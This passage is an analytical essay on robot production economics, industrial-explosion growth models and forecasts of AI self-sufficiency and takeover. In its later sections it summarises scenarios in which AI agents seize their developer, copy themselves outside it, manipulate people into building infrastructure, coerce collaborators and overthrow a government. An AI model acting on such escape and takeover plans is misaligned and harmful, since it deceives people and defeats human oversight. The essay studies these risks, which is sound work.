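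Years of reading may be the wrong unit for measuring the data gap. *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World*, in Scientific American, quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun's calculation that a four-year-old has seen 50 times more data than the largest language models. At that rate, a child sees as much in about a month as a language model reads in all its training. Most of what the child sees is repetitive, so his figure probably understates the gap as much as Goldberg's comparison overstates it. Neither figure is an estimate of how much data a robot needs to learn plumbing.

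Goldberg's remedy is to use ordinary engineering to make robots good enough to sell, then collect data while they work. Ambi Robotics' sorting machines already do this. A fleet of 100,000 robots running day and night would record 100,000 years of experience in one year, while 1,000 robots would take a century. Lower prices could therefore improve robots' abilities indirectly, if they led companies to use many more robots and so collect the data sooner. This only works once the robots are useful enough for somebody to keep them running.

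### From a working machine to a common one

A robot that works well can still take many years to spread. In 2015 the head of Google's self-driving car project, which became Waymo, said his team was committed to making sure his 11-year-old son would never need a driving licence. In 2016 Ford promised to mass-produce a car without a steering wheel by 2021. A decade later, Waymo carries passengers in 11 cities, but nobody can buy a fully self-driving car.

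Part of that delay came from the software's limited ability. According to Lee, Waymo's software handled about 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, and it was very hard to predict how long reaching 99.99% would take. The rest of the delay came afterwards, when the company had to obtain and maintain cars and deal with legal opposition.

Starship's delivery robots are a simpler case, since they are basically wheeled boxes that carry lunch at four miles an hour. Lee saw them on a university campus six years before his debate with Cotra and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but the robots are still far from everywhere. He guesses that they needed more engineering and human maintenance than expected, and that delivering lunch doesn't earn much. He doesn't think they needed a technological breakthrough.

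These examples are a better guide to how quickly companies adopt robots than to how quickly an AI could use them. Low profits would not deter an AI that wanted robots for its own survival, and it might ignore regulators. More capable AI could also find rare errors faster than Waymo did, though it would still have to search for them and keep the machines in repair. Brooks wrote in 2025 that every driverless taxi service still had people monitoring the cars, either remotely or from the passenger seat.

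## Models of an economy in which robots build robots

If AI could do all the work that people do, factories could build the robots that work in them, and output of physical goods might double about once a year instead of every few decades. Two groups of researchers reached this figure by different methods. In the more detailed of their models, robots are such a small part of the cost of industry that making them free would hardly speed up growth. But the first doubling takes several years, because the world would start with few robots and too few of the machines that make them.

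### When workers can be manufactured

A company that doubles its machines today also has to find people to run them. The population grows slowly, so investors soon run out of factories worth building. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* explains that automating labour would remove this limit, because companies could add workers by spending money, as they do with machines. This year's output would pay for more workers, who would produce a larger output next year, and this feedback would drive an industrial explosion.

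The feedback would be weak if these workers were very expensive. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the economic arguments, treats the cost of building an AI system that can replace a worker as a key parameter. Suppose a country produces $20 trillion of goods and services a year and spends $1 trillion of it on machines that can each replace one worker. It gains 20 million workers a year if each machine costs $50,000, which is about 12% of the American labour force of 165 million, but only two million, or about 1%, if each costs $500,000.

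Robots also need factories, tools and power stations to work with, and an economy has to reproduce all of these to keep growing. The simplest model counts everything as capital:

yearly growth = s × a − d

Here s is the share of output reinvested in new capital, a is yearly output per dollar of capital, and d is the share of capital that wears out each year. Suppose a robot economy has $100 billion of capital, produces $80 billion of goods a year, reinvests half of them and loses 10% of its capital to wear. Its growth rate is sa − d = 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.1, or 30% a year, so it doubles in about 2.6 years. If it reinvested everything, it would grow by 70% a year and double in about 1.3 years.

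Today's economy can't grow like this by saving more. If companies kept adding machines without adding workers, many machines would stand idle and *a* would fall.

### Three stages of an industrial explosion

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes how growth might speed up. It is a rough note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to master office work before physical work, so at first it would direct people. Workers would wear cameras and microphones so that an AI could watch them, advise each one and reorganise whole factories around what it learned.

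Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI could raise physical output about tenfold. AI coaching would make ordinary workers about as productive as the best ones (a factor of 2), and better planning would make ordinary firms about as productive as the top ones (a factor of 3). Office workers who had lost their jobs to AI would move into manual work (another factor of 2). Multiplying these factors gives 12, which they round down. A forum version of *The Industrial Explosion* suggests the increase could happen within a few years.

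Tenfold is probably too high. The factors overlap, since the best firms are partly the ones with the best workers, and twice as many people can't produce twice as much without more machines and materials. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which sets out Damon Binder's technical work on the same subject, gives a much smaller figure for better management. A factory at the 90th percentile of its industry makes about 50% more than the average one from the same inputs. Binder attributes about a third of the differences between factories to things AI could improve, such as management and training. That implies a gain of roughly a sixth, compared with Davidson and Hadshar's factor of 3. The two estimates may measure productivity differently, but shortages of machines and materials would hold back even a well-run factory.

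Even a doubling of output would matter, because it wouldn't require any robots. People working under AI direction could build the first robot factories. They could also refuse to, but that safeguard disappears once the factories run themselves.

The next stage in their account is the fully autonomous factory. Many kinds of machine would make parts for one another and together reproduce the whole set, though no single robot would copy itself. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how fast it could double if AI were cheap and plentiful but physical technology were no better than today's.

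They first ask how long industry takes to produce its own value in new equipment. American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (They write billions, evidently by mistake, but the ratio is the same.) If all that value had been new capital, manufacturers would have needed about two years to reproduce what they had. This leaves out the cost of the labor to build the equipment, but it assumes that factories keep their present hours, whereas robots could work through the night. Better management by AI might cut the time by a further factor of two to four, so they estimate about a year or less.

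Their other estimate starts with a single robot. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive would do $240,000 of work a year, so if it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. But that price is for a robot built in an existing factory, whose owner spreads the cost of the building over perhaps ten years. If the number of factories has to double every year, each one has to pay for itself in a year, so the building adds ten times as much to the cost of each robot. Building factories quickly also costs more. These corrections raise the doubling time to one or two years. Removing the pay of human engineers and managers brings it back to about a year, though Davidson and Hadshar have less confidence in this method.

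They are right to trust it less, because the $240,000 depends on wages, which would probably fall once robots were competing for the same jobs. But the robots' earnings wouldn't have to fund the expansion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar calculation for a $100,000 robot and points out that outside investors would rush to fund anything so profitable. The number of robots would then grow as fast as factories could build them, regardless of how much each robot earned.

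Growth could also accelerate, because halving the cost of robots would double the growth rate. Davidson and Hadshar expect that production will have to double between one and five times for the cost to halve, which is a learning rate between 13% and 50% under Wright's law. The lower rates deserve more weight, because 50% is ARK Invest's estimate for industrial robots, on which the firm based a badly mistaken sales forecast. If costs halve every three doublings, as they do in the economy as a whole, and the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each. Twelve doublings, a 4,000-fold increase, would then take under six years, compared with twelve at a constant growth rate.

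This requires that robots and everything they use get cheaper together. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that factories or infrastructure might improve more slowly and delay the rest.

The last stage Davidson and Hadshar describe is nanotechnology, in which extremely small machines build things from the bottom up. Small things can copy themselves faster, partly because they have more surface for their weight and can absorb materials more quickly. Rats can double in number in about six weeks and fruit flies in days, so they take days or weeks as the shortest time in which robots might ever double. Flies are evidence that such speeds are possible, but not of when engineers could match them. A more modest version, which needs no new physics, is a self-copying machine shop built at a fifth of normal size. An engineer commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimated that such a shop could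 double in about five weeks, because most industrial processes run faster when everything is smaller.

### Binder's model of American industry

In his August 2026 essay, Binder asks what would happen if AI could do every job in industry at a competitive cost, with no other new technology. He uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed them in the 1930s. In 1945 he used them to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he was right to within a couple of percentage points. Binder's tables cover 402 American industries in 2017, the most recent year with detailed tables. A series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, gives the calculations behind the essay. It uses the 398 industries whose products the tables also list separately.

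The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how fast an economy like this can grow. *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012) explains that to grow by a given factor, the economy must produce at least that many times as much of every good as it uses up. The maximum growth rate comes from the largest factor that some mix of industries can achieve.

Suppose a simple economy has 100 machines and 50 tonnes of steel. In a year, each machine can either turn a tonne of steel into another machine or make 1.5 tonnes of steel from ore, and machines never wear out. Fifty machines use the steel to build 50 more, while the other fifty make 75 tonnes of steel. The next year starts with 150 machines and 75 tonnes of steel, so both have grown by 50%, and splitting the machines evenly would increase both by 50% again. If more than half the machines were building machines, they would run short of steel, and if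 fewer were, some steel would go unused.

Binder does the same calculation for all of American industry. He also accounts for the machinery and buildings that each industry needs, how fast they wear out, and the robots and computers that would replace its workers. The table gives the resulting doubling times in years. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption | Factories keep present hours | Factories run day and night |
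|---|---|---|
| Robots and computing are free | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| A robot costs $30,000, and computing has a realistic cost | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Mining and energy need twice as much capital | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| New equipment takes a month to come into use, and buildings six months | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

This is the basis for the essay's claims that output would double roughly every year, and in under two years with construction delays. The essay also says an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months. That figure seems to leave out delays and more expensive mining, because it is close to the doubling time at half the day-and-night growth rate in the second row. Including them makes the doubling time over two years.

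A simple formula shows why delays matter more when growth is fast. If capital would grow at a rate a without delays, and new capital takes τ years to come into use, its actual growth rate g satisfies

g = a × e^(−gτ)

For the second row of the table, a is 0.79 per year when factories run day and night. This rate is compounded continuously, so the doubling time is 0.69 divided by the rate. A delay of half a year reduces g to about 0.58 and raises the doubling time from 10½ months to 14. The delay slows growth because the steel and machines in an unfinished factory produce nothing, when in a fast-growing economy they could have been making a lot.

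Data from 18 rich countries give rates similar to the American one. Later in the series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that redesigning industry for robots could cut the doubling time to four to eight months. Companies could stop building offices and use cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. They could also return to production methods from 1947, which needed more workers but fewer machines. Binder is much less sure of some of these gains, which come from extrapolating far beyond present-day estimates.

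### What a tenfold price rise would do

A $30,000 robot that works around the clock does the work of about four full-time employees. At $70,000 each, those employees would cost $280,000 a year, so replacing a dollar of yearly pay requires about ten cents' worth of robots. The data centre that runs the robot's AI adds about five cents. Replacing all 165 million American workers would therefore require at most about $1.7 trillion of robots and computers. The model includes about $34 trillion of factories, machinery, power stations and other fixed capital, so the robots and computers would add only about 5% to that.

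Free robots would shorten the economy's doubling time by only about five weeks, because robot makers account for just 1.4% of output in the fastest-growing mix of industries. Data centres account for 0.5%, construction for 19.5% and machinery for 17.1%. A forecaster who tracked only the price of humanoids would therefore miss most of the costs.

Binder goes further in his essay and says that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would make no significant difference. His own technical results don't support that. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, such a rise cuts the growth rate by about 40%, from 0.56 to 0.33 a year, and lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1, or from 0.9 to 1.5 if factories run day and night. At present operating hours, the ten doublings needed for a thousandfold increase in robots would take 21 years instead of 12, which would substantially delay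 any plan that depends on such an increase.

The doubling time rises almost linearly with the price of a robot, by about five weeks for each additional $30,000 if the cost of computing rises in proportion. At the roughly $112,000 that UBTech appears to charge for a full-size humanoid, output would double in about a year and a half. Few buyers would probably still be paying $300,000 after a thousandfold increase in output. If the price fell by 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, ten doublings would cut it by nearly 90%.

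A slow robot has the same effect as an expensive one. Binder's robot does the work of four people because it never stops. If it did the work of only one, it would cost four times as much per job. The model would still work at that cost, but not if the robots needed human supervision. If one person can supervise five robots, even the entire American labour force could supervise only 825 million, and growth would then depend on the supply of people again.

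The cost of chips is less certain than the cost of robot bodies. Binder assumes that matching one human brain takes 10¹⁵ operations a second, the middle of a plausible range that spans four orders of magnitude. If it took a hundred times as many, the computers needed to replace a dollar of yearly pay would cost about $5 instead of five cents. Binder says in a comment that a thousandfold increase could strongly limit growth, but he expects falling computing costs to make any such problem brief.

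### Why the first doubling is slow

The annual doublings begin only after the economy has the right mix of industries. Suppose the economy in the example of machines and steel starts with 100 machines but only ten tonnes of steel. It can build at most ten new machines in the first year, however much anyone is willing to pay, so the number of machines grows by 10% instead of 50%.

The United States would start in a similar position. Machinery makes up 1.1% of its output, and the mix of industries that grows fastest needs about 16 times that share. Primary metals would have to rise from 0.6% to 6.7%. *The AI Industrial Explosion* follows this transition year by year. It measures the economy's size by the output of electricity and other utilities, because everything needs energy. If people's consumption stays at its present level, utility output first doubles after 4.3 years at present operating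 hours, or 2.4 years if factories run day and night. Realistic construction delays lengthen the 2.4 years to about four. A second doubling then takes a little over two years in one of Binder's typical cases.

More money would help only until saving reaches about 70% of output, because makers of capital goods can't expand fast enough to use more than that. Converting existing buildings and equipment would save a few months at most, since people are still using most of them and many of the rest are houses.

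Robots could easily become more expensive during this period, even as they got cheaper to make. Binder expects investors to bid against each other for machinery and builders, which would raise the prices of physical goods and might draw more people into factory work.

In Binder's model, there are about 20 million robots in the fourth year after AI becomes able to do all physical work, and hundreds of millions by the eighth. The 20 million figure roughly matches Denain and Rivière's upper estimates for humanoid production after a surge in demand. On that schedule, a takeover that needed 20 million robots could not happen for about four years, while one that needed 10,000 could happen almost immediately.

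The size of the initial investment has only a moderate effect on how soon output doubles. In a simpler version of the model, outsiders invest a fixed share of gross domestic product (GDP), the yearly output of the whole economy, in a separate sector that robots run. Total output doubles in about five years if they invest 13% of GDP a year, and in about twelve if they invest 0.1%. An AI that gained control of only a small industrial region would therefore be in a weak position for about a decade, and the rest of the world could see it building factories during that time.

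### Work that resists automation

These calculations assume that machines can do all the work. Binder also considers what would happen if people still had to do one task in 20. Workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. In general, if machines can do a share m of the work, output can grow at most by a factor of

1 / (1 − m)

Automating 99% of the work would allow a hundredfold increase, compared with only a doubling if half were automated. The formula also assumes that people can do the remaining work and will move to where it is. Timothy B. Lee's example of the Chilean mine shows how hard that could be when the work is scattered.

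Some economists expect such bottlenecks to be the main limit on growth for decades. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti model production as a chain of tasks in which plenty of one can't make up for a shortage of another. A farm with a thousand tractors still loses its crop if nobody can fix the irrigation. They estimate that the productivity of machines has grown at least five percentage points a year faster than that of people, and that American business would have had almost no productivity growth since 1950 if machines had not taken over more tasks from people. Growth therefore depends on how fast machines take over the tasks that remain.

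Jones and Tonetti find that growth speeds up, but very slowly. Output is 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher in 2060. They also model different long-run outcomes, including one where growth eventually becomes explosive and one where people keep doing a few tasks forever. Output per person is nearly the same in all of them for the first 75 years.

They call their own numbers very preliminary. They asked ChatGPT to estimate the share of tasks that machines had taken over in each industry, and they describe this as the weak point in their results. A larger problem is that they assume future automation will follow the pattern of the past. If AI learns most of the remaining work within a few years, the past seven decades of automation are a poor guide to what follows. But if the last tasks aren't automated until 2060, Binder's growth rates may be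 correct but not apply until then. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, writes that Binder's analysis shows that an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little information about how likely it is.

Explosive growth may not require automating the last tasks quickly. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) model machines that learn tasks from data in *Data-Driven Automation*. In their model, even when machines eventually take over every task, the share left to people shrinks slowly in the long run. Growth still becomes explosive once companies can keep investing in more machines, while wages stagnate.

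### Know-how, energy and resistance

An input-output table lists a chip factory's purchases but omits its engineers' knowledge, much of which is unwritten. This is why Heninger thought an AI that killed everyone would struggle to replace them. In Binder's scenario, the engineers are still alive and can teach, and the AI can learn continually on the job. Davidson and Hadshar suggest having workers wear cameras, which would record much of what they never wrote down. These advantages should make learning faster, but probably not instant. According to Gasgoo, a new maker of reducers takes three to five years to reach stable mass production, whereas the delays in Binder's model mostly last months.

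Chips are the hardest case. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued that doubling the output of advanced chips every year could be the real bottleneck, because the industry is so complex and its equipment takes so long to arrive. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, so it could afford to build extra capacity to make up for slow deliveries. But their small share of the cost is little reassurance if the chips are unavailable. Binder had also not looked into the question in detail, and he allowed that one of his broader categories might hide the problem.

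Metals would slow growth less. Doubling the stock of buildings and equipment would require roughly as much copper as people have ever mined, and mines would have to dig poorer ore. Binder estimates that shortages of copper and other metals would lower his growth rate of 0.79 by only about 0.02, because mining is a small part of the economy and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring.

Energy matters more. Growing the economy fourfold with present methods would use up most of the world's oil, and burning coal instead would be disastrous for the climate. Switching entirely to solar power with batteries reduces the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.45, and switching to nuclear reduces it to 0.50. In either case, the economy doubles in around a year and a half. The solar figure is too optimistic because it includes only four hours of battery storage, which Binder agrees is not enough.

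The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that the world doesn't have enough of the resources it now uses to increase output thirtyfold. Binder's own figures for oil support this if industry never changes its methods. But thirtyfold growth is almost five doublings, and an AI or a government could gain overwhelming industrial superiority well before the fifth doubling.

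Governments could forbid this kind of automation. *Explosive growth from AI automation* concludes that stopping it would generally require lasting global cooperation, which might not be feasible when automation is so profitable. Binder thinks that at least one country would eventually allow robot factories, and that its rivals would feel forced to follow. This is a good argument against relying on a permanent ban, but a delay of five or ten years might still be possible, since large factories and power stations are hard to hide.

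Companies might also adopt robots slowly for ordinary commercial reasons. Binder calls a few years of slow adoption a "rounding error" beside the uncertainty over whether sufficiently capable AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. That is fair for predicting the date of an industrial explosion, but not for estimating how much time people would have to stop a dangerous AI.

Others doubt that anybody would want so many goods. A reader of Binder's series asked who would buy a car every other day. Demand could grow a long way first, since giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Another commenter pointed out that arms races have no natural limit, and that an AI expanding its own factories would need no customers.

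### Who would gain power

The models make very different demands on AI, and they have different consequences for power.

| Model | What AI has to be able to do | Likely effect on power |
|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labour (Davidson and Hadshar) | Watch, plan and instruct | Whoever directs the workers gains output, but workers can refuse |
| Autonomous robot factories (Davidson and Hadshar) | Control machines as well as people control their bodies | A leading country could gain a decisive military and economic advantage |
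| Automated American industry (Binder) | Every industrial job, at competitive cost, with no new inventions | Industrial strength no longer depends on population |
| Chain of tasks (Jones and Tonetti) | Take over further tasks gradually | Little sudden advantage from industrial growth |

Binder calculates that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year gives the leader four times its rival's production. The advantage would be smaller at first. If the leader's electricity output takes four years to double, a two-year lead gives it only about 40% more electricity. But the output of machinery and metals doubles within months in his transition model, so a government that wanted weapons could expand weapons production long before its whole economy had doubled.

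A country's willingness to save could matter as much as its head start. Suppose two equal countries could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year if they reinvested everything. After two years, a country that did so would be producing over twice as much as one that reinvested half. This would favour governments that can hold down their citizens' consumption. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast with Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, discusses whether authoritarian states could lose the race to build advanced AI and still win the industrial race.

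The podcast also suggests that having twice a rival's GDP could amount to a 30-year lead in technology. That comparison seems doubtful for the kind of growth Binder describes. An economy that doubles by building more of the same factories can make twice as many of the same weapons, but developing better ones would require AI to speed up research as well.

Binder expects governments to have less reason to listen to their people if they no longer need them as workers, taxpayers or soldiers, as already happens in some countries that depend on oil revenue. A small group could then hold power without the population's consent, even if every robot obeyed its owners. If the robots obeyed an AI instead, the AI would have the same advantage. Davidson and Hadshar expect that a faster industrial explosion would make AI able to overthrow humanity sooner, because many routes to a takeover involve controlling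 new factories and machines.

Slow growth would not necessarily make other kinds of catastrophe less likely. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that the weak links that delay the benefits of AI may also bring the dangers closer, because raising output requires automating nearly every task in the chain, while disrupting just one may be enough to do great harm. An AI that is superhuman only at software could help somebody hack the financial system or a virology lab decades before robots could run a steelworks.

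## What forecasters expect, and why they disagree

The forecasts with the earliest dates for AI takeover depend mainly on what AI can do inside computers, and they don't require a large fleet of robots first. Forecasts of when AI could survive without people have later dates that vary much more, because they depend on when machines will be able to do nearly all physical work.

### Ten years or fifty

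Cotra and Lee gave different dates for self-sufficient AI when they debated it in 2026. Cotra, who works at METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, thinks it is more likely than not within ten years. In a post that January, Cotra had also written that it might arrive within five. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. He also thinks there is a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

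They disagree less about how fast factories can scale up robot production. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype that has everything one would want from a human body to 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired machines. Cotra asked him to imagine that output doubles every year. At that rate, companies that made 10,000 robots in the first year would have built a total of 100 million after about 12 more years and a billion after just under 16, both within Lee's range.

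The larger disagreement is about whether this growth has already started. Cotra points out that companies build thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids a year, and she mainly blames software for how little they can do. If she is right, the growth has started, and better AI will make the robots useful as output rises. Lee thinks today's robot bodies are too clumsy and fragile to count, so for him the growth begins with a prototype that nobody has built. If self-sufficiency arrives in 2076 and mass production takes 10 to 20 years, that prototype appears between 2056 and 2066. That is a long time to develop better hands and sturdier joints, so Lee must expect other obstacles to cause some of the delay.

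One of these is repair. Lee accepts that learning curves make manufacturing costs fairly predictable, but he sees no similar way to predict when robots will become durable. He imagines a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. If ten million robots each wore out one joint a week, they would need 520 million new joints a year, enough to build about 17 million new robots with 30 joints each. If each robot wore out one joint a year instead, they would need only ten million.

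Lee also expects people and robots to keep working side by side for a long time. A simple machine can often do 90% of a job more cheaply than a humanoid, as long as a person carries the parts to it. Many of the remaining tasks are in awkward places, such as connecting a cable at the top of a telephone pole or in a crawl space. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to learn most of these tasks at about the same time. She compares this with office work, where programmers wrote separate software for arithmetic and chess, but AI learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time through very broad training. The comparison works only if robots can get equally broad training data, and the roboticist Ken Goldberg considers the shortage of such data the largest obstacle for robots.

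Chip factories are a harder case because so much of the knowledge needed to run them is unwritten. Lee thinks that if every employee of the semiconductor industry disappeared and left behind only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan, he argues, know details such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI on the most valuable of this work, because automating it is profitable. She adds that a sufficiently general AI could do an unfamiliar job badly at first, then improve by reading and experimenting.

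Lee was not sure that automating the remaining work in chip factories would be profitable. He assumed that they had already automated most of their routine work, so replacing the remaining staff would save wages but not necessarily produce more chips. Cotra replied that the profit would come from building more factories, since demand from AI companies already strains the capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of their chips. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable, but he suspected that the main difficulty was passing on experts' knowledge. That partly supports Cotra, because a costly shortage of expertise gives companies a strong reason to teach it to AI.

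Cotra's odds also include routes that bypass conventional robots. Superintelligent systems in a data centre might direct people and robots in laboratory research to develop tiny, partly biological machines that can copy themselves. Lee accepts that a clever enough AI would probably find some way, but thinks it might take decades. He points out that aircraft outdo birds in some respects, yet engineers are still far from building a machine that has a bird's energy efficiency and can land on a branch. A hand that heals after a cut may be just as hard to make from steel and plastic. Because Cotra's ten-year forecast covers both routes, evidence that humanoid robots will stay expensive should lower her odds only partly.

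### How many people AI still needs

Cotra guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people. She thinks the risk of takeover depends a great deal on whether that number is a million, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000. Once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, an AI could manage with a small group of people it had coerced or who had willingly joined its side.

If the number is 30 million now and halves every year, it will take about 15 years to reach 1,000. To get there in ten years, it would have to halve every eight months. The decline may not be that smooth, because one good general-purpose robot could replace many kinds of worker at once. Cotra wants someone to map the whole chain of AI production, from mines and power plants to chip factories, and count the people in it each year. She also expects a period when nobody can tell whether AI is self-sufficient, because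 people will still be doing odd jobs throughout the chain and it won't be clear how hard they would be to replace.

Lee thinks an AI could run a whole society through people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could do everything people do, but he doubts that those people would accept it. In *Teleoperated Humans*, Kaufman (2026) expects a milder form of this to spread soon. Drivers already let navigation software choose the route while they steer, and he argues that AI will direct much more physical work in the same way, because many things that are hard for robots are easy for people. If he is right, AI could have large effects on the physical world while needing nearly as many people as it does now.

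### What would change their minds

Cotra would track how good robot hands are and how many humanoids companies make. She wants to know whether hands are poor because nobody knows how to build better ones or because building them isn't profitable yet. If an engineer with $100 million could build an excellent hand today, cost is the remaining obstacle, and higher production might lower it. If general-purpose robotics made no progress over the next couple of years, she would expect self-sufficiency through robots to come later. She would also think progress was slow if machines weren't taking over more of the work of making chips and generating power.

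Lee would watch the number of humanoids, their abilities, and above all their cost and how easily people can repair them. A rapid rise in their number would suggest he was wrong, even if the robots weren't very good. Rapid progress in specialised robots would not persuade him. Cotra would count a chip factory replacing its last porters with carriers on rails as a step towards self-sufficiency, but Lee would want to know who repairs the carriers.

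Unitree increased its humanoid production tenfold in 2025, which looks like the sign Lee described, but its growth slowed sharply in 2026. Most of its humanoids also went to laboratories and shows rather than to employers, who would have learned how often the robots break.

### Forecasts of robot numbers and prices

Denain and Rivière released a series of forecasting questions with their study of robot production on Metaculus, a website where people publish probability estimates and build up a track record. Rivière is himself a professional forecaster there. These were the forecasts on several of his robotics questions on 5 December 2026:

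| Question | Forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Will anyone launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031? | 80% | 31 |
| Will a military deploy at least 5,000 quadrupeds in a conflict zone before 2031? | 50% | 85 |
| Will Russian or Ukrainian forces deploy a million ground robots in one year before 2031? | 25% | 53 |
| What share of the world's precision reducers will Chinese makers ship by the end of 2030? | 67% | 11 |
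| When will general-purpose robots first manage to put up a small house without human help? | August 2032 | 16 |

Most of these questions had only a few respondents, some of whom had probably read the study, so the forecasts aren't an independent check on it.

The forecasters evidently don't expect a shortage of money. $500 billion would buy about 20 million humanoids at the average price Unitree charged in 2025. They are much less confident about the ground robots. Notes on that question give 15,000 for Ukraine alone in 2025 and an expected 30,000 in 2026. Both figures are far higher than the 1,028 ground robots that had passed through Ukraine's state purchasing systems by mid-2026, perhaps because army units also buy or build their own. Reaching a million by 2030 from 30,000 would require doubling every nine or ten months, about as fast as quadruped production has been growing.

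An older Metaculus question is whether a general-purpose robot that can learn new tasks from video will sell for under $20,000 before 2030. Forecasters put the chance at 42% in October 2025 and 74% by July 2026. The forecast is mostly about ability, because several humanoids already cost less than $20,000, but buyers can't program the cheapest ones, let alone teach them with a video.

In October 2025, the 23 forecasters on another Metaculus question, opened in 2024, expected companies to have sold about 3.5 million humanoids for housework before 2031. To reach that total, yearly output would have to grow about 2.7-fold every year from the 16,000 humanoids made in 2025, even if every one went to a home. The total is within the range implied by Denain and Rivière's estimates for humanoids of all kinds, which assume a huge surge in demand at the end of 2027. Sales on that scale would require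 a household robot much more useful than any now on the market.

Forecasters also disagree about how many workers one robot can replace. In a comment on Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, a question about how employment in those jobs will change, Rivière writes that eliminating seven million jobs takes "a lot of robots". If each robot does the work of four full-time employees, as in Damon Binder's model, fewer than two million would be enough. A robot that works one ten-hour shift at 60% of human speed does about three quarters of one person's job, so eliminating the same seven million jobs would take about nine million robots. A forecast of robot numbers is therefore of little use for predicting job losses, or an AI's independence, unless it also specifies what the robots can do.

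In June 2026, Metaculus forecasters estimated that commercially available robots would first be able to assemble a personal computer on their own in August 2030. That date and the one for building a house fit Cotra's expectations much better than Lee's. But a robot could pass either test without being able to do the job reliably for years, and assembling a computer is far easier than making its chips.

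Investors may put money into robots well before the robots earn any. State of AI, which publishes yearly predictions about the industry, says it was right about humanoids as products but wrong about how much capital they would attract. Investment reached roughly $3 billion in 2025, up from $1.4 billion the year before. State of AI now tracks whether customers reorder after a trial, how many hours the robots work, and how often people have to step in.

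### Forecasts of dangerous AI

"AI timelines" can refer to several dates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes, among others, the dates when an AI gains some ability, when it affects the physical world, when people can no longer change the outcome, and when everyone is dead. A lack of robots could delay the last date by decades without delaying the first.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is mainly concerned with ability. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predict that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean roughly that a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers in the world and no AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Neither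 milestone requires any robots, so both could happen on schedule even if Lee is right about self-sufficiency. (They also describe the AI in the second forecast as better than top experts at "virtually all tasks", which would be a much stronger claim if it included plumbing.)

The group's best-known scenario is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). According to Cotra, the hostile AI in that scenario becomes self-sufficient partly by getting people to provide infrastructure without realising what it is for. The AI eventually needs a great many machines, but it doesn't have to own them at the start.

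Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who helped invent training AI on human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board, fears a takeover much sooner. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a podcast interview from November, he put the risk of a takeover in the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed. He gave superintelligence perhaps a one-in-three chance of arriving within that year if nobody slowed down. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises his view as a 50% chance of disaster if developers go as fast as they can.

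Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, outlines the path that Christiano described. A group of AI agents gains control of the company that made them and copies itself to computers outside the company. Billions of copies then take over the internet's infrastructure and finally overthrow the US government. The early steps need only software, but overthrowing the government needs some form of force or obedience. A year is far too short to build millions of humanoid robots, so the AI would have to rely on people and existing machines.

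Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, objects to that last step. He takes recent incidents of AI agents hacking companies seriously, but argues that seizing military power is much harder than many safety researchers suggest. He quotes a scenario by Cotra in which governments and armies may already depend fully on AI systems by the time those systems turn against them. In her scenario, the AI has plenty of weapons because the army has bought them. Her dispute with Steckler is therefore about how much control armed forces will hand over to AI, and how soon. Robot prices have little bearing on that dispute, also because armies will pay far more for a weapon than an employer would pay for a humanoid robot.

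Other forecasters expect a long interval between expert AI and the automation of everything else. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He expects that during 2027 AI will be able to make robots fold laundry at roughly human speed, but full automation also includes every job that is rarer, more delicate or harder to reach.

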